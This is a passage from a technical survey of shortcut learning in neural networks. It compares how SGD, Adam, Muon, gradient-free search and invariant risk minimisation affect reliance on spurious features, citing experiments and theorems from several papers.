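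When the pixel and the digit conflicted, the network trained with SGD followed the digit more often, and the network trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. Training for 100 passes didn't appear to change SGD's preference. A simple classifier trained on the last hidden layer could recover both features from either network, so both networks had learned both features, and the choice of optimiser affected how strongly they used each one.

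SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright. When only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel, SGD compared the same way with both Adam and Muon. These comparisons use the best accuracy reached at any point in training, and finding that point requires test images in which the shortcut is absent or wrong.

Dragutinović and colleagues also used a *routing task*, which tests whether a network finds a shared rule and contains no shortcut. A linear network receives one of four numbers from one of seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers, and must produce the matching vector at one of seven outputs. All routes pass through the same 64×64 hidden layer. Training covers only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output.

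The networks trained with SGD and spectral descent both fitted the 14 combinations perfectly, but only the SGD network also got the other 35 right. Under SGD, a component that many routes share receives gradient from all of them and grows fastest. Spectral descent removes this advantage by making all components grow at the same speed, and the network memorised each route separately.

They found a similar result for Muon in a transformer with two attention layers. The transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of various sizes, and was then tested on a step size missing from training. It generalised to the new step size when trained with SGD but not with Muon. SGD's advantage disappeared when they replaced squared error with cross-entropy, or added layer normalisation or extra feedforward layers. Most language models use all three, so this is weak evidence that they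 would learn more general rules if trained with SGD. All the experiments ran within minutes on a single graphics card.

### Whether the stronger signal decides the winner

The two sets of results are compatible if the outcome depends on which feature gives the stronger signal early in training. SGD increases the lead of the stronger feature, while Adam and Muon reduce it. SGD would then help when the stable feature is stronger, as when the stable feature is a whole digit and the shortcut is one faint pixel, while Adam and Muon would give the stable feature a better chance when the shortcut is stronger. Vasudeva and colleagues chose datasets of the second kind, with shortcuts that are simpler than the stable feature. Dragutinović and colleagues propose this explanation, and varying the brightness of the pixel tests it directly because nothing else about the data changes.

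Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, provide a harder test. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons on 8,192 examples with 3,124 inputs, most of them noise. Two of their tasks contain a single simple shortcut:

- In the **vote task**, the label is the majority of 17 random signs, and the shortcut matches it 90% of the time in training.
- In the **pairs task**, the label is the product of two signs, as in XOR. Which pair counts depends on the example, and the three possible pairs apply to 60%, 30% and 10% of the data. The shortcut matches the label 65% of the time.

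The shortcut matched the correct label in half of the test examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, for SGD with momentum, Adam and Muon.

| Task and test examples | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes, shortcut right | 98.2 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Votes, shortcut wrong | 35.7 | 38.3 | 24.7 |
| Pairs, shortcut right | 90.0 | 81.7 | 90.2 |
| Pairs, shortcut wrong | 81.7 | 72.3 | 83.4 |

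The vote task contradicts the explanation. A single vote agrees with the majority of 17 only 60% of the time, so the shortcut is by far the strongest individual signal. Muon should therefore have relied on the shortcut less than SGD did, but it relied on it more than either of the other optimisers. Adam should also have had an advantage over SGD, because the stable evidence is spread over many inputs, but its overall accuracy was only 0.3 points higher, and in some runs it was lower. Muon can learn the votes, since all three optimisers reached about 80% when Zhang and Liu blanked out the shortcut. Zhang and Liu chose learning rates and stopping points using validation data in which the shortcut still worked, which favours models that use it, but they did this for all three optimisers.

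In the pairs task, neither sign in a pair alone predicts the label, so the shortcut is easier to learn first. Muon did slightly better than SGD, as the explanation predicts, but Adam did clearly worse than both. Muon's main advantage was on the rarest pair, where it scored 67.6% and SGD scored 55.6%. This advantage disappeared when Zhang and Liu kept the weights on the background noise fixed during training, which raised both scores to between 84% and 85%. So at least part of the difference between the optimisers came from how they handled irrelevant inputs rather than the shortcut.

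A third experiment has no shortcut and tests whether the optimisers differ in how well they learn complex rules. The label is the parity of up to 20 noisy signs, and the network has 64 hidden neurons. All three optimisers scored above 97% for parities of up to 8 signs. With 10 signs, SGD reached 84.8%, Adam 78.1% and Muon 75.0%, while the Bayes-optimal predictor would reach 99.8%. With 13 or more signs, all three were at chance. Muon's best learning rate was the lowest one tried for every parity from 7 to 12 signs, so a lower one might have narrowed the gap.

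This is compatible with Vasudeva and colleagues' finding that Adam did better on staircase functions. A network can learn a staircase one term at a time, but no smaller subset of the signs in a parity gives any information about its value. Adam's advantage may therefore depend on the stable feature having parts that a network can learn separately.

Zhang and Liu ran 17 more optimiser configurations on their tasks. On the vote task, the 20 configurations scored between 62.2% and 71.4%. Blanking out the shortcut raised the scores of SGD, Adam and Muon by 12 to 18 points each, and all three then beat the best score that any of the 20 configurations reached with the shortcut present.

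## What networks learn when no gradient is used

Comparing SGD with a method that uses no gradient can show how much of a learned bias comes from following the gradient. The simplest such method, *guess and check*, redraws all the weights at random until the resulting network classifies every training example correctly. Each draw is independent of the last, so the network can't learn simple features before complex ones. If the networks it returns still rely on a shortcut, gradient descent can't be the reason.

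The method is practical only for tiny training sets. Coin flips would match 16 binary labels about once in 65,536 tries and 32 labels about once in 4.3 billion.

### The volume hypothesis

Guess and check returns a typical member of the set of weight settings that fit the data. If $P$ is the distribution of the random weights, its expected error on new examples is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P}\big[\text{test error}(\theta)\ \big|\ \text{training error}(\theta) = 0\big].$$

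The *volume* of a group of weight settings is the probability that a randomly drawn setting belongs to the group, given that it fits the training data. According to the *volume hypothesis*, settings that also work on new examples have far more volume than settings that don't. If so, almost any search that reached zero training error would usually find a network that works on new examples, and the choice of optimiser would matter little.

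Volume can also favour a shortcut. Suppose we change the two-number bird task so that shape and background both always agree with the label in training. A linear model with weight $a$ on shape and $b$ on background fits these data whenever $a + b > 0$, but it gets a waterbird on land right only if $a > b$. Half of the settings that meet the first condition also meet the second, so guess and check follows the shape half the time. If the background input is ten times as large, the conditions become $a + 10b > 0$ and $a > 10b$. With normally distributed weights, only 6% of the settings that fit the data then follow the shape. A search without gradients can therefore be biased towards a larger feature, because more of the weight settings that fit the data use it.

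A single waterbird on land in the training set would remove this bias, because a model this small, unlike a larger network, can't memorise an exception.

### Whether SGD does better than random draws

In an early comparison, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2020) trained an image network with 11 gradient methods and two non-gradient methods. The network generalised far better than a linear model with every method, which suggested that the choice of optimiser wasn't the main reason it generalised well.

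Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, went further and used guess and check itself. They also used Pattern Search, which tries changes to the weights and keeps those that lower the loss. With few training examples, both methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. The paper concludes that the implicit bias behind good generalisation doesn't depend strongly on the optimiser.

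Peleg and Hein (2024) argue in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that this comparison put SGD at a disadvantage. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, to tell zeros from sevens using 16 MNIST images, and for each method they collected 2,000 networks that fitted all 16. When they drew the initial weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard initialisation, which uses smaller weights, SGD reached 96.3%.

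The scale of the weights does not affect guess and check, because multiplying one layer of this ReLU network by a positive number changes the size of the output but not the predicted class. Scale does have a large effect on SGD. Large weights produce large outputs, so as soon as the network classifies an example correctly, the margin is large and the gradient from that example is tiny. SGD therefore almost stops when it reaches zero training error, and the network it returns is not much better than a random one that fits the training data.

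In another experiment, Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved test accuracy in almost all cases. The better networks must therefore take up only a small part of the volume, which counts against the strong form of the hypothesis.

The architecture still explains a lot. Guess and check reached 82.8% accuracy from 16 images, where chance was 50%, and SGD then cut the error rate from 17.2% to 3.7%. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the question of why large networks generalise at all from why some generalise better than others. This evidence suggests that random draws largely answer the first question, but that the optimiser is important for the second.

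### Width and depth

The two groups also disagree about the effect of width. Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check improved in wider networks, while Peleg and Hein found that its average accuracy stayed about the same and only SGD improved. They disagree because they compared networks differently. Rescaling the weights can lower the loss without changing any prediction, so Chiang and colleagues divided each output by the product of the layers' norms, then compared networks with similar normalised losses. Peleg and Hein divided by the steepest slope of the output with respect to the input, which relates more directly to the distance between an image and the decision boundary. Among networks with the same value of this second measure, guess and check became less accurate as width increased. The average over all networks that fit the training data doesn't depend on either measure,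 so it is safer to rely on.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied width and depth in a model simple enough for proofs. The task is to recover an unknown matrix $W^*$ of low rank from $n$ measurements, each of which is a weighted sum of its entries. The model is a product of weight matrices,

$$W = W_d W_{d-1} \cdots W_1,$$

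sometimes with an activation function between the layers. In their experiments, $W^*$ has 25 entries and rank one, which leaves only nine free numbers. There are 15 measurements, so a method that favours low rank has enough information, while a method without that preference knows nothing about the other ten directions.

| Change to the network | Guess and check | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
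| Wider image network (Peleg and Hein) | About the same | Better |
| Deeper image network (Peleg and Hein) | Worse | Worse or about the same |
| Wider matrix product (Alexander and colleagues) | Worse, down to chance | Good throughout |
| Deeper matrix product (Alexander and colleagues) | Better, approaching gradient descent | Good throughout |

Alexander and colleagues prove the effect of width for linear, tanh and other antisymmetric activations. Each entry of a very wide product is a sum of many random terms, so the entries behave like independent draws from a normal distribution. Fitting the 15 measurements then gives no information about the ten unmeasured directions, and guess and check does no better there than a random matrix. With normally distributed weights, the difference from chance shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the width. They also restate an earlier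 theorem showing that gradient descent from small initial weights recovers the matrix in a two-layer linear version. Gradient descent therefore provably generalises better than guess and check in this case.

Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions more than others, and the differences compound until one direction dominates. The product is then close to rank one before the model has seen any data. If $W^*$ also has rank one, the probability that guess and check fits the measurements but fails to recover $W^*$ falls at least as fast as $1/d$. The proof assumes a linear network and rescales the random weights so that the product keeps a fixed size. It also relies on $W^*$ having rank one, which matches the architecture's bias, so it doesn't show that depth would help with a matrix of higher rank.

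The width theorem also has a gap. It fixes how closely the network must fit the measurements before increasing the width, so a stricter requirement at each width might still give good results.

### The smallest network that explains the data

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more general guarantee. They consider a ReLU network with $D$ layers of $W$ neurons and choose its weights uniformly from all the settings that fit the data within a small tolerance. If a much smaller network, with $d$ layers of $w$ neurons, could compute the true function, then with high probability the error rate on new examples is at most about

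$$\frac{C\,wWD\,\log q}{n},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\log q$ grows in proportion to $d+2$. The bound grows with the size of both networks, but it rises only in proportion to $W$, while the number of weights in the large network rises with $W^2$. A smaller explanation of the data also lowers the bound, even though the rule for choosing the weights takes no account of simplicity.

The proof compares the volume of weight space filled by good networks with the volume filled by bad networks that fit the training examples. A large network can compute the small network's function by using $w$ neurons in each layer and ignoring the rest. Only the weights leading into those neurons, roughly $wWD$ out of $W^2D$, need particular values, so such settings fill at least a share $e^{-wWD\log q}$ of the weight space. A network with error rate $\varepsilon$ fits $n$ independent examples with probability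 at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Once $\varepsilon n$ is well above $wWD\log q$, the bad networks that fit take up much less space than the good ones.

The bound only becomes useful with a great deal of data. Suppose two layers of five neurons can compute the true function, and the large network has five layers of 1,000 neurons, or about four million weights. There are ten inputs, all weights and inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the tolerance is 0.01. Even with $C = 1$, the bound falls below 100% only after about 1.3 million examples. It is only an upper bound, so it doesn't conflict with the accuracy that guess and check achieved from 16 images.

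### Simple functions in untrained networks

Random networks could favour small explanations because most weight settings compute simple functions. Mingard and colleagues tested this on functions with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are $2^{128}$ such functions. They drew 100 million random weight settings for a ten-layer network and recorded which function each one computed. The probability of a function fell exponentially with its complexity, which they measured by how well the list of its 128 outputs could be compressed.

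They then trained the network with a variant of SGD on 64 of the 128 inputs. With ordinary initial weights, the most common learned function was typically simpler than the target function. When they drew a tanh network's initial weights from a distribution eight times as wide, random networks were less biased towards simple functions, and training typically produced functions more complex than the target. So the architecture and the initial weights affect what SGD learns.

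Mingard and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which SGD was about as likely as random sampling to find particular functions. Peleg and Hein object that the comparison relies on an approximation for infinitely wide networks.

The bias towards simplicity depends on the activation function. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly the output of an untrained network varies across its input space. Virtually all random ReLU networks computed slowly varying functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, greater depth or larger weights made the functions much more complex. Residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass it, made all the networks simpler.

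They also built a network with no preference for slow variation by adding up sine waves of all frequencies with random strengths. Guess and check no longer found solutions that generalised when they used this architecture. Chiang and colleagues' results therefore depend on the networks they sampled, and the volume hypothesis can't hold for every architecture.

Peleg and Hein found that randomly drawn weights fit the training labels less often in deeper image networks, and they took this as a sign that deeper networks compute more complex functions. But Teney and colleagues found that ReLU networks stay simple at any depth, which suggests that deep random networks may fit the labels less often because they are too simple and give most images the same label.

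### Shortcuts and the choice of activation

Teney and colleagues also ran a shortcut experiment, though they trained the networks by gradient descent. Each input showed a digit next to a band of colour, and the target was a number proportional to both the digit and the strength of the colour. To see which feature a network used, they randomised one of the two during testing. They varied the architecture by multiplying the input to each activation function by a constant. With tanh, sine and Gaussian activations, a small constant led networks to use the colour. A medium constant gave the best accuracy on the digit, and larger ones reduced it.

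In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later used an outer training loop to choose the shape of the activation function. The images combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either part was enough to predict the label. A ReLU network used only the digit, and its accuracy on the photographs was no better than chance (10%). The researchers then learned one activation function using validation images in which only the photograph was informative, and another using images in which only the digit was. Switching between the two functions shifted the network's reliance between the photograph and the digit.

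Both experiments changed the architecture but still used gradient descent, and the learned bias changed, so architecture is itself a cause. Training still mattered with the activation designed for photographs, because the network came to rely mainly on the digit if it was trained long enough. Learning that activation also required validation data in which the shortcut no longer worked, which people often don't have.

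### When the shortcut gives the smaller explanation

A preference for small explanations could lead guess and check to a shortcut even in case B, if the shortcut plus memorised exceptions is a smaller explanation than the stable feature alone. This is an inference from the theory, and none of the papers tests it.

Madhow and Wang provide a rough price for memorising. In one version of their theorem, an adversary changes $m$ of the $n$ training labels by a limited amount, and the network must fit the changed labels too. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound on its disagreement with the true function becomes

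$$\frac{W(wD + m)\,d}{n}.$$

The proof attaches to the small network a "memorization gadget" that produces a narrow spike in the output at each changed example. The same construction could combine a shortcut with spikes for the examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

Suppose the stable feature needs $w_c$ neurons per layer, the shortcut needs $w_s$, and there are $k$ exceptions. If the depths are similar, the two explanations have sizes of about $w_cD$ and $w_sD + k$, so the shortcut gives the smaller one when

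$$k < (w_c - w_s)\,D.$$

With five layers, 50 neurons per layer for the stable feature and 10 for the shortcut, this holds for up to 200 exceptions. More data from the same source would bring more exceptions and eventually give the stable feature the advantage. The max-margin theory's comparison of weight norms is similar, because the weight norm needed to use the shortcut also grows with the number of exceptions.

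We can't tell from this comparison which explanation guess and check would find, because the size of the smallest network gives only a minimum for an explanation's volume. The actual volume of either explanation may be far larger.

The theorem without label changes also applies to the stable feature, so it guarantees low average error once there is enough data. But a model that always follows a shortcut that is right 95% of the time has an average error of only 5%. The theorem can rule out such a model only when its bound on average error falls below 5%, which would take about 26 million examples in the earlier example. With less data, a model can satisfy the bound and still get every exception wrong.

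### Evolution strategies still estimate a gradient

Guess and check is too slow for ordinary training, so people who want to avoid gradients usually use *zeroth-order* methods, which evaluate the loss but never differentiate it. *Evolution strategies*, a widely used family of these methods, try many random perturbations of the current weights, measure the loss for each, and move the weights towards the perturbations that gave a lower loss.

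On average, the popular version with normally distributed noise is gradient descent on a smoothed loss. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give the formula, which for a loss $L$ reads

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_v\big[L(\theta + \sigma v)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_v\big[v\,L(\theta + \sigma v)\big].$$

Here $v$ is a list of independent standard normal numbers and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. When $\sigma$ is small, $L(\theta+\sigma v)$ is close to $L(\theta) + \sigma\, v^\top\nabla L(\theta)$. On average, the first term contributes nothing to the update and the second contributes the ordinary gradient. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of functions, the update converges to the ordinary gradient as the number of weights $d$ grows, provided $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt d$.

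In the two-number bird task, the average first step of evolution strategies is exactly the same as that of gradient descent, whatever the value of $\sigma$. If training on the smoothed loss continues indefinitely, the weight on background also levels off at the same value as under gradient descent. They therefore wouldn't avoid the shortcut in this task.

With larger noise, the smoothed loss can differ a lot from the original in a deep network, because it also penalises weight settings where small changes raise the loss. A comparison with SGD would then change the objective as well as the optimiser. Existing large-scale comparisons also change more than the optimiser. Sarkar and colleagues trained a recurrent language model whose weights and calculations use only integers, with up to 1,048,576 perturbations per step. It reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a model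 trained by SGD. But the SGD model was a transformer, so the difference can't be attributed to the optimiser.

### Noise from a strong shortcut

Zeroth-order methods may even be more vulnerable to shortcuts than backpropagation, the usual way of computing the exact gradient. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue this in *EVA-0* for test-time adaptation, in which a deployed model keeps adjusting itself on new, unlabelled data. A common objective is to make the model's predictions more certain. The model can achieve this by drawing better boundaries between the classes, or just by scaling up all its outputs. Chen and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean the second solution, not a spurious feature of the input.

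Suppose the true gradient $g$ has a component $A$ along the shortcut direction. A zeroth-order method with one random perturbation $z$ estimates the gradient as

$$\hat g = (g^\top z)\,z.$$

This estimate is right on average, but its variance is at least $A^2$ in every direction perpendicular to the shortcut. The random perturbation mixes the directions, so a strong shortcut signal adds noise to the estimate in every other direction. Backpropagation avoids this noise because it computes each component separately.

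Experiments by Chen and colleagues fit this argument. They used both methods to adapt an image classifier to corrupted photographs. When the predictions were about equally certain under both methods, the zeroth-order method had increased the size of the outputs much more. Zeroth-order adaptation also became considerably more accurate when they changed the objective so that scaling up the outputs no longer helped.

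The same algebra would apply to a spurious feature, although Chen and colleagues don't test one. If the gradient is 10 for the shortcut's weight and 1 for the stable feature's weight, a one-perturbation estimate has a standard deviation of about 14 for the first and 10 for the second. The signal is then 0.7 times the noise for the shortcut but only 0.1 times the noise for the stable feature. Averaging over 100 perturbations would make both signals ten times as clear, so the problem is most serious for methods that use few perturbations, such as EVA-0, which evaluates the model only twice for each image.

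### The missing experiment

None of the papers on gradient-free methods discussed here reports training a network on data with a spurious input feature and then testing it with that feature reversed. The closest evidence is the rule learner that learned the asthma pattern, but it wasn't a neural network, and the shortcut helped it predict outcomes in its data.

A researcher could use guess and check to test directly whether the optimiser causes the bias, at the scale that Peleg and Hein used. They could add a coloured patch to 16 images of zeros and sevens, with the colour matching the digit in all but one or two, and collect networks that fit all 16. They could then reverse the colours in new images, measure how often the networks follow the colour, and compare them with networks of the same architecture trained with properly initialised SGD. If the guess-and-check networks followed the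 colour just as often, the optimiser would be an unlikely cause of the bias in that task. The result might not carry over to larger datasets, because memorising one or two exceptions is much easier than memorising hundreds.

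## Invariant risk minimisation: how it works and when it fails

Changing the optimiser affected how much networks relied on a shortcut, but not in a consistent direction. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps gradient descent and changes the objective instead. It uses differences between environments, so it needs a record of which environment each training example came from.

### From a two-level problem to a penalty

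IRM splits the model into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every training environment. If $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, which this literature calls the risk, the problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

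This problem has two levels. Checking the condition for one representation means finding the best classifier in each environment, and the search starts again whenever $\Phi$ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues simplify it in three steps:

1. **They turn the condition into a penalty.** The distance between $w$ and the best classifier seems a natural choice, but in the linear example it jumps just as the weight on the shortcut reaches zero. They use the slope of the risk with respect to $w$ instead, which is zero when $w$ is the best classifier.
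2. **They fix $w$.** Otherwise training could shrink the penalty without changing any prediction, by scaling the features down and the classifier up.
3. **They reduce $w$ to the number 1, which multiplies the output.** For linear models, they prove that a classifier with more weights adds nothing.

The result is a practical version of IRM, which they call IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \left[\, R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial R_e(w\cdot\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\,\right].$$

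Here $\Phi$ is the whole model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope in the penalty shows whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in that environment. If the penalty is zero, no such rescaling would lower the loss in any training environment.

The number $w$ stays fixed during training. The optimiser adjusts the weights inside $\Phi$ by following the gradient of the whole expression, so IRMv1 learns by gradient descent just as ERM does. With SGD, squaring the slope from a single minibatch would overstate the penalty on average, because noise makes the square larger. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore multiply the slopes from two separate minibatches, whose errors cancel on average.

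### The penalty in the linear example

In the linear example, $Y$ has a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$, and the noise variance $s$ differs between environments. If the loss is half the squared error, the slope for a model with output $f$ is $\mathbb{E}[f^2]-\mathbb{E}[fY]$. For each input on its own, this gives

$$f=aX_1:\ \ s\,a(a-1), \qquad\qquad f=cX_2:\ \ c\,\big[(2s+1)c-2s\big].$$

The first slope is zero at $a=1$ in every environment. Apart from $c=0$, the second is zero only at

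$$c=\frac{2s}{2s+1},$$

which is 2/3 for $s=1$ and 8/9 for $s=4$. No single non-zero $c$ works in both environments. A model with $c=0$ ignores its input and also has no penalty, but its ordinary loss is high, so the first term of the objective rules it out.

The penalty also excludes mixtures of the two inputs. For $f=aX_1+bX_2$, the slope is

$$s\,(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2.$$

This can be zero at two different values of $s$ only if the bracket and $b^2$ are both zero. Then $b=0$ and $a$ is either 0 or 1, so two environments are enough to identify the cause. The ERM solution for the pooled data, with weights of 0.29 and 0.71, has a slope of 0.31 at $s=1$ and −0.31 at $s=4$, so its outputs are too large in the first environment and too small in the second.

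However, a finite $\lambda$ only brings the model close to the stable solution. Near that solution, adding a small weight $b$ on $X_2$ lowers the ordinary loss in proportion to $b$, while the smallest possible penalty grows only as $b^4$. The weight left on $X_2$ is about 0.24 at $\lambda=100$ and 0.06 at $\lambda=10{,}000$. Reducing it to 0.006 requires a $\lambda$ of about 10 million.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested a larger version with ten causes, ten effects and three training environments. Some variants had hidden variables that influenced both the inputs and the target, and some gave the model only scrambled mixtures of the inputs. IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM in all eight variants, usually by orders of magnitude.

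### Results on ColoredMNIST

The same reasoning applies to ColoredMNIST. A model that uses only colour minimises its loss by outputting ±1.39 in the training environment where colour is right 80% of the time, and ±2.20 in the one where it is right 90% of the time. A model that uses only shape minimises its loss by outputting ±1.10 in both. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, that Arjovsky and colleagues report for small fully connected networks, averaged over ten runs.

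| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75 | 75 |

IRM removed most of the reliance on colour, although nobody had identified colour as the shortcut. It still scored 6 points below the network trained without colour. Its outputs also weren't fully stable across environments, especially the most confident ones. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that too few examples had such outputs to estimate the difference.

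A large network could make the penalty ineffective by memorising the training set. With cross-entropy, an example with margin $m$ contributes $-m/(1+e^m)$ to the slope, which is about −0.0005 at a margin of 10. A network that confidently fits every training example therefore has almost no penalty in any environment, whichever features it uses. Group DRO had a similar weakness on CelebA, where it made no difference until a stronger weight penalty prevented a perfect fit.

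### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed IRM in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, using a simple model of classification in which every feature is the label times some strength, plus normally distributed noise. The strength is constant for stable features and varies between environments for shortcuts. If the inputs are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best stable predictor only when there are more environments than shortcut features.

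An example with two shortcuts and two environments shows why. Suppose the shortcuts have strengths 1 and 3 in the first environment and 3 and 1 in the second, with the same amount of noise. Neither has a constant relation to the label, but their sum has strength 4 in both environments. A model that uses the sum alongside the stable features can therefore meet IRM's condition exactly. The extra information gives it a lower loss than a model that uses only the stable features, so IRM selects it. If the strengths become −1 and −3 in a new environment, the sum predicts the wrong label. A third training environment, with strengths 1 and 1, would have ruled the sum out.

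The linear example and ColoredMNIST each have one shortcut and two environments, so they meet the requirement. It is harder to meet with photographs, because backgrounds can vary in many ways and datasets often come from only a few sources. Arjovsky and colleagues had already called their theorem pessimistic because it requires more environments as the representation gets larger, but they found that two were enough in their experiments.

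For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that has an IRM penalty near zero but is not stable. It uses only stable features for inputs close to the training environments and follows the ERM solution everywhere else. With 100 shortcut features, it can match the ideal predictor on all but about four in a million training examples. In an environment far from the training ones, it follows the ERM solution on nearly all inputs. If the shortcuts reverse strongly enough in that environment, it gets almost every example wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that several later variants of IRM have the same weakness.

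The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but doesn't show how likely SGD is to find it. A network would have to learn two rules and switch between them at the edge of the training data. The linear result is more worrying in practice because the best solution to the IRM problem itself uses the shortcuts, so better training wouldn't help.

### What the practical version fails to check

IRMv1 tests only whether rescaling all the outputs would help, which is a weaker condition than the original one. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show what this can cost in a version of ColoredMNIST with just two inputs, shape and colour, each +1 or −1. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time everywhere. Colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. They compared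 exact solutions, using half the squared error as the loss:

| Method | Colour wrong 20% | Colour wrong 25% | Colour wrong 90% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with only the rescaling test | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The last predictor outputs about ±0.96 when shape and colour agree and ±0.29 when they disagree. All three predictors have the same accuracy because the sign of their output always follows shape. However, the last predictor's confidence depends on colour even more than under ERM.

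Adding more environments of this kind wouldn't expose the problem, because the slope in the penalty changes linearly with how often colour is wrong. If the slope is zero in two environments, it is zero in all of them, including the test environment. The original IRM condition is stricter because it compares across environments how often the prediction is right at each output value. When shape and colour agree, they are right 97.3% of the time in the first environment and 96.4% in the second, and this difference is enough to reject the predictor.

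Experiments on ColoredMNIST with squared error couldn't have revealed this flaw. Solving the equations shows that the unwanted solution exists only if shape disagrees with the label less than about 14.6% of the time, and in ColoredMNIST it disagrees 25% of the time.

Kamath and colleagues also warn that IRM is very fragile to sampling. Even a truly stable feature rarely has exactly the same relation to the label in two finite samples. The code that Arjovsky and colleagues released uses 25,000 images in each ColoredMNIST training environment. At that size, the share of images whose shape matches the label typically differs from 75% by about a quarter of a percentage point. Requiring exact equality would therefore rule out shape as well as colour, leaving only a model that ignores its input.

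### The penalty and the loss pull in different directions

A penalty avoids that strict requirement, but someone has to choose its strength, $\lambda$. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that the gradients of the ordinary loss and the penalty generally conflict, so a step that lowers the loss often raises the penalty, and vice versa. If $\lambda$ is too small, the shortcut remains, and if it is too large, the model fails to learn useful features. The results also depend on how long the network trains with ERM before the penalty takes effect. On a modified ColoredMNIST, IRMv1 usually needed an exhaustive search over both settings to reach its best accuracy.

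In some cases, no value of $\lambda$ works. Chen and colleagues give an example, similar to the one from Kamath and colleagues, in which an unwanted predictor has zero penalty and a lower ordinary loss than the stable one. The unwanted predictor therefore has a lower total loss for every $\lambda$.

Their remedy adds a third term, taken from V-REx, which penalises differences between the environments' losses. In the table above, the original IRM solution has a loss of 0.18 in both training environments, while the unwanted solution has 0.15 and 0.17. Chen and colleagues prove that the combined objective leaves only the stable solutions in every two-input problem of this form. They also adjust the weights on the three terms during training, and report that this made IRMv1 perform well on six datasets from WILDS.

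The extra V-REx term relies on the label being equally noisy in every environment. In the linear example, the stable predictor has a mean squared error of 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, so the term would penalise the correct answer.

### When IRM should do better than ERM

Ahuja and colleagues proved that ERM stays biased in some linear and polynomial models. In the same models, IRM comes close to the stable predictor with finite data, provided there are enough environments. Their analysis allows some slack in the IRM condition to deal with the sampling problem, but halving the guaranteed distance to the stable predictor can take up to 16 times as many examples.

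They tested this on ColoredMNIST and three new versions of it. IRM did much better than ERM on the original and on two of the new versions, one in which a hidden variable links colour and label, and one in which colour also depends on the label itself. In the third new version, which belongs to case B, the correlation comes only from which images enter the dataset, and neither method was clearly better.

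So IRM mainly helps with case A. Arjovsky and colleagues make a similar distinction in a dialogue at the end of their paper. They expect ERM to do well when humans annotate the labels, and see more use for IRM when the labels come from elsewhere, such as when a model predicts the result of a tumour biopsy from an X-ray.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed in 2020 to compare methods of *domain generalisation*, which means training on several environments and testing on a new one. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed tested 14 algorithms with one standard procedure on seven image datasets. These tests showed that most of the gains in earlier papers came from inconsistent evaluation. With current networks and data augmentation, ERM performed as well as the best specialised methods.

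One of the datasets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A method trains on three of these styles and is then tested on the fourth. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists these accuracies, in per cent:

| Style held out for testing | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 86.2 | 83.0 |
| Cartoon | 76.0 | 74.5 |
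| Photo | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| Sketch | 77.1 | 71.1 |
| Average | 83.8 | 81.1 |

IRM was no better than ERM on any style and 6 points worse on sketches. Some newer methods in the same comparison beat ERM. One of them, Fishr, which makes the gradients vary by similar amounts in each environment, averaged 85.5%.

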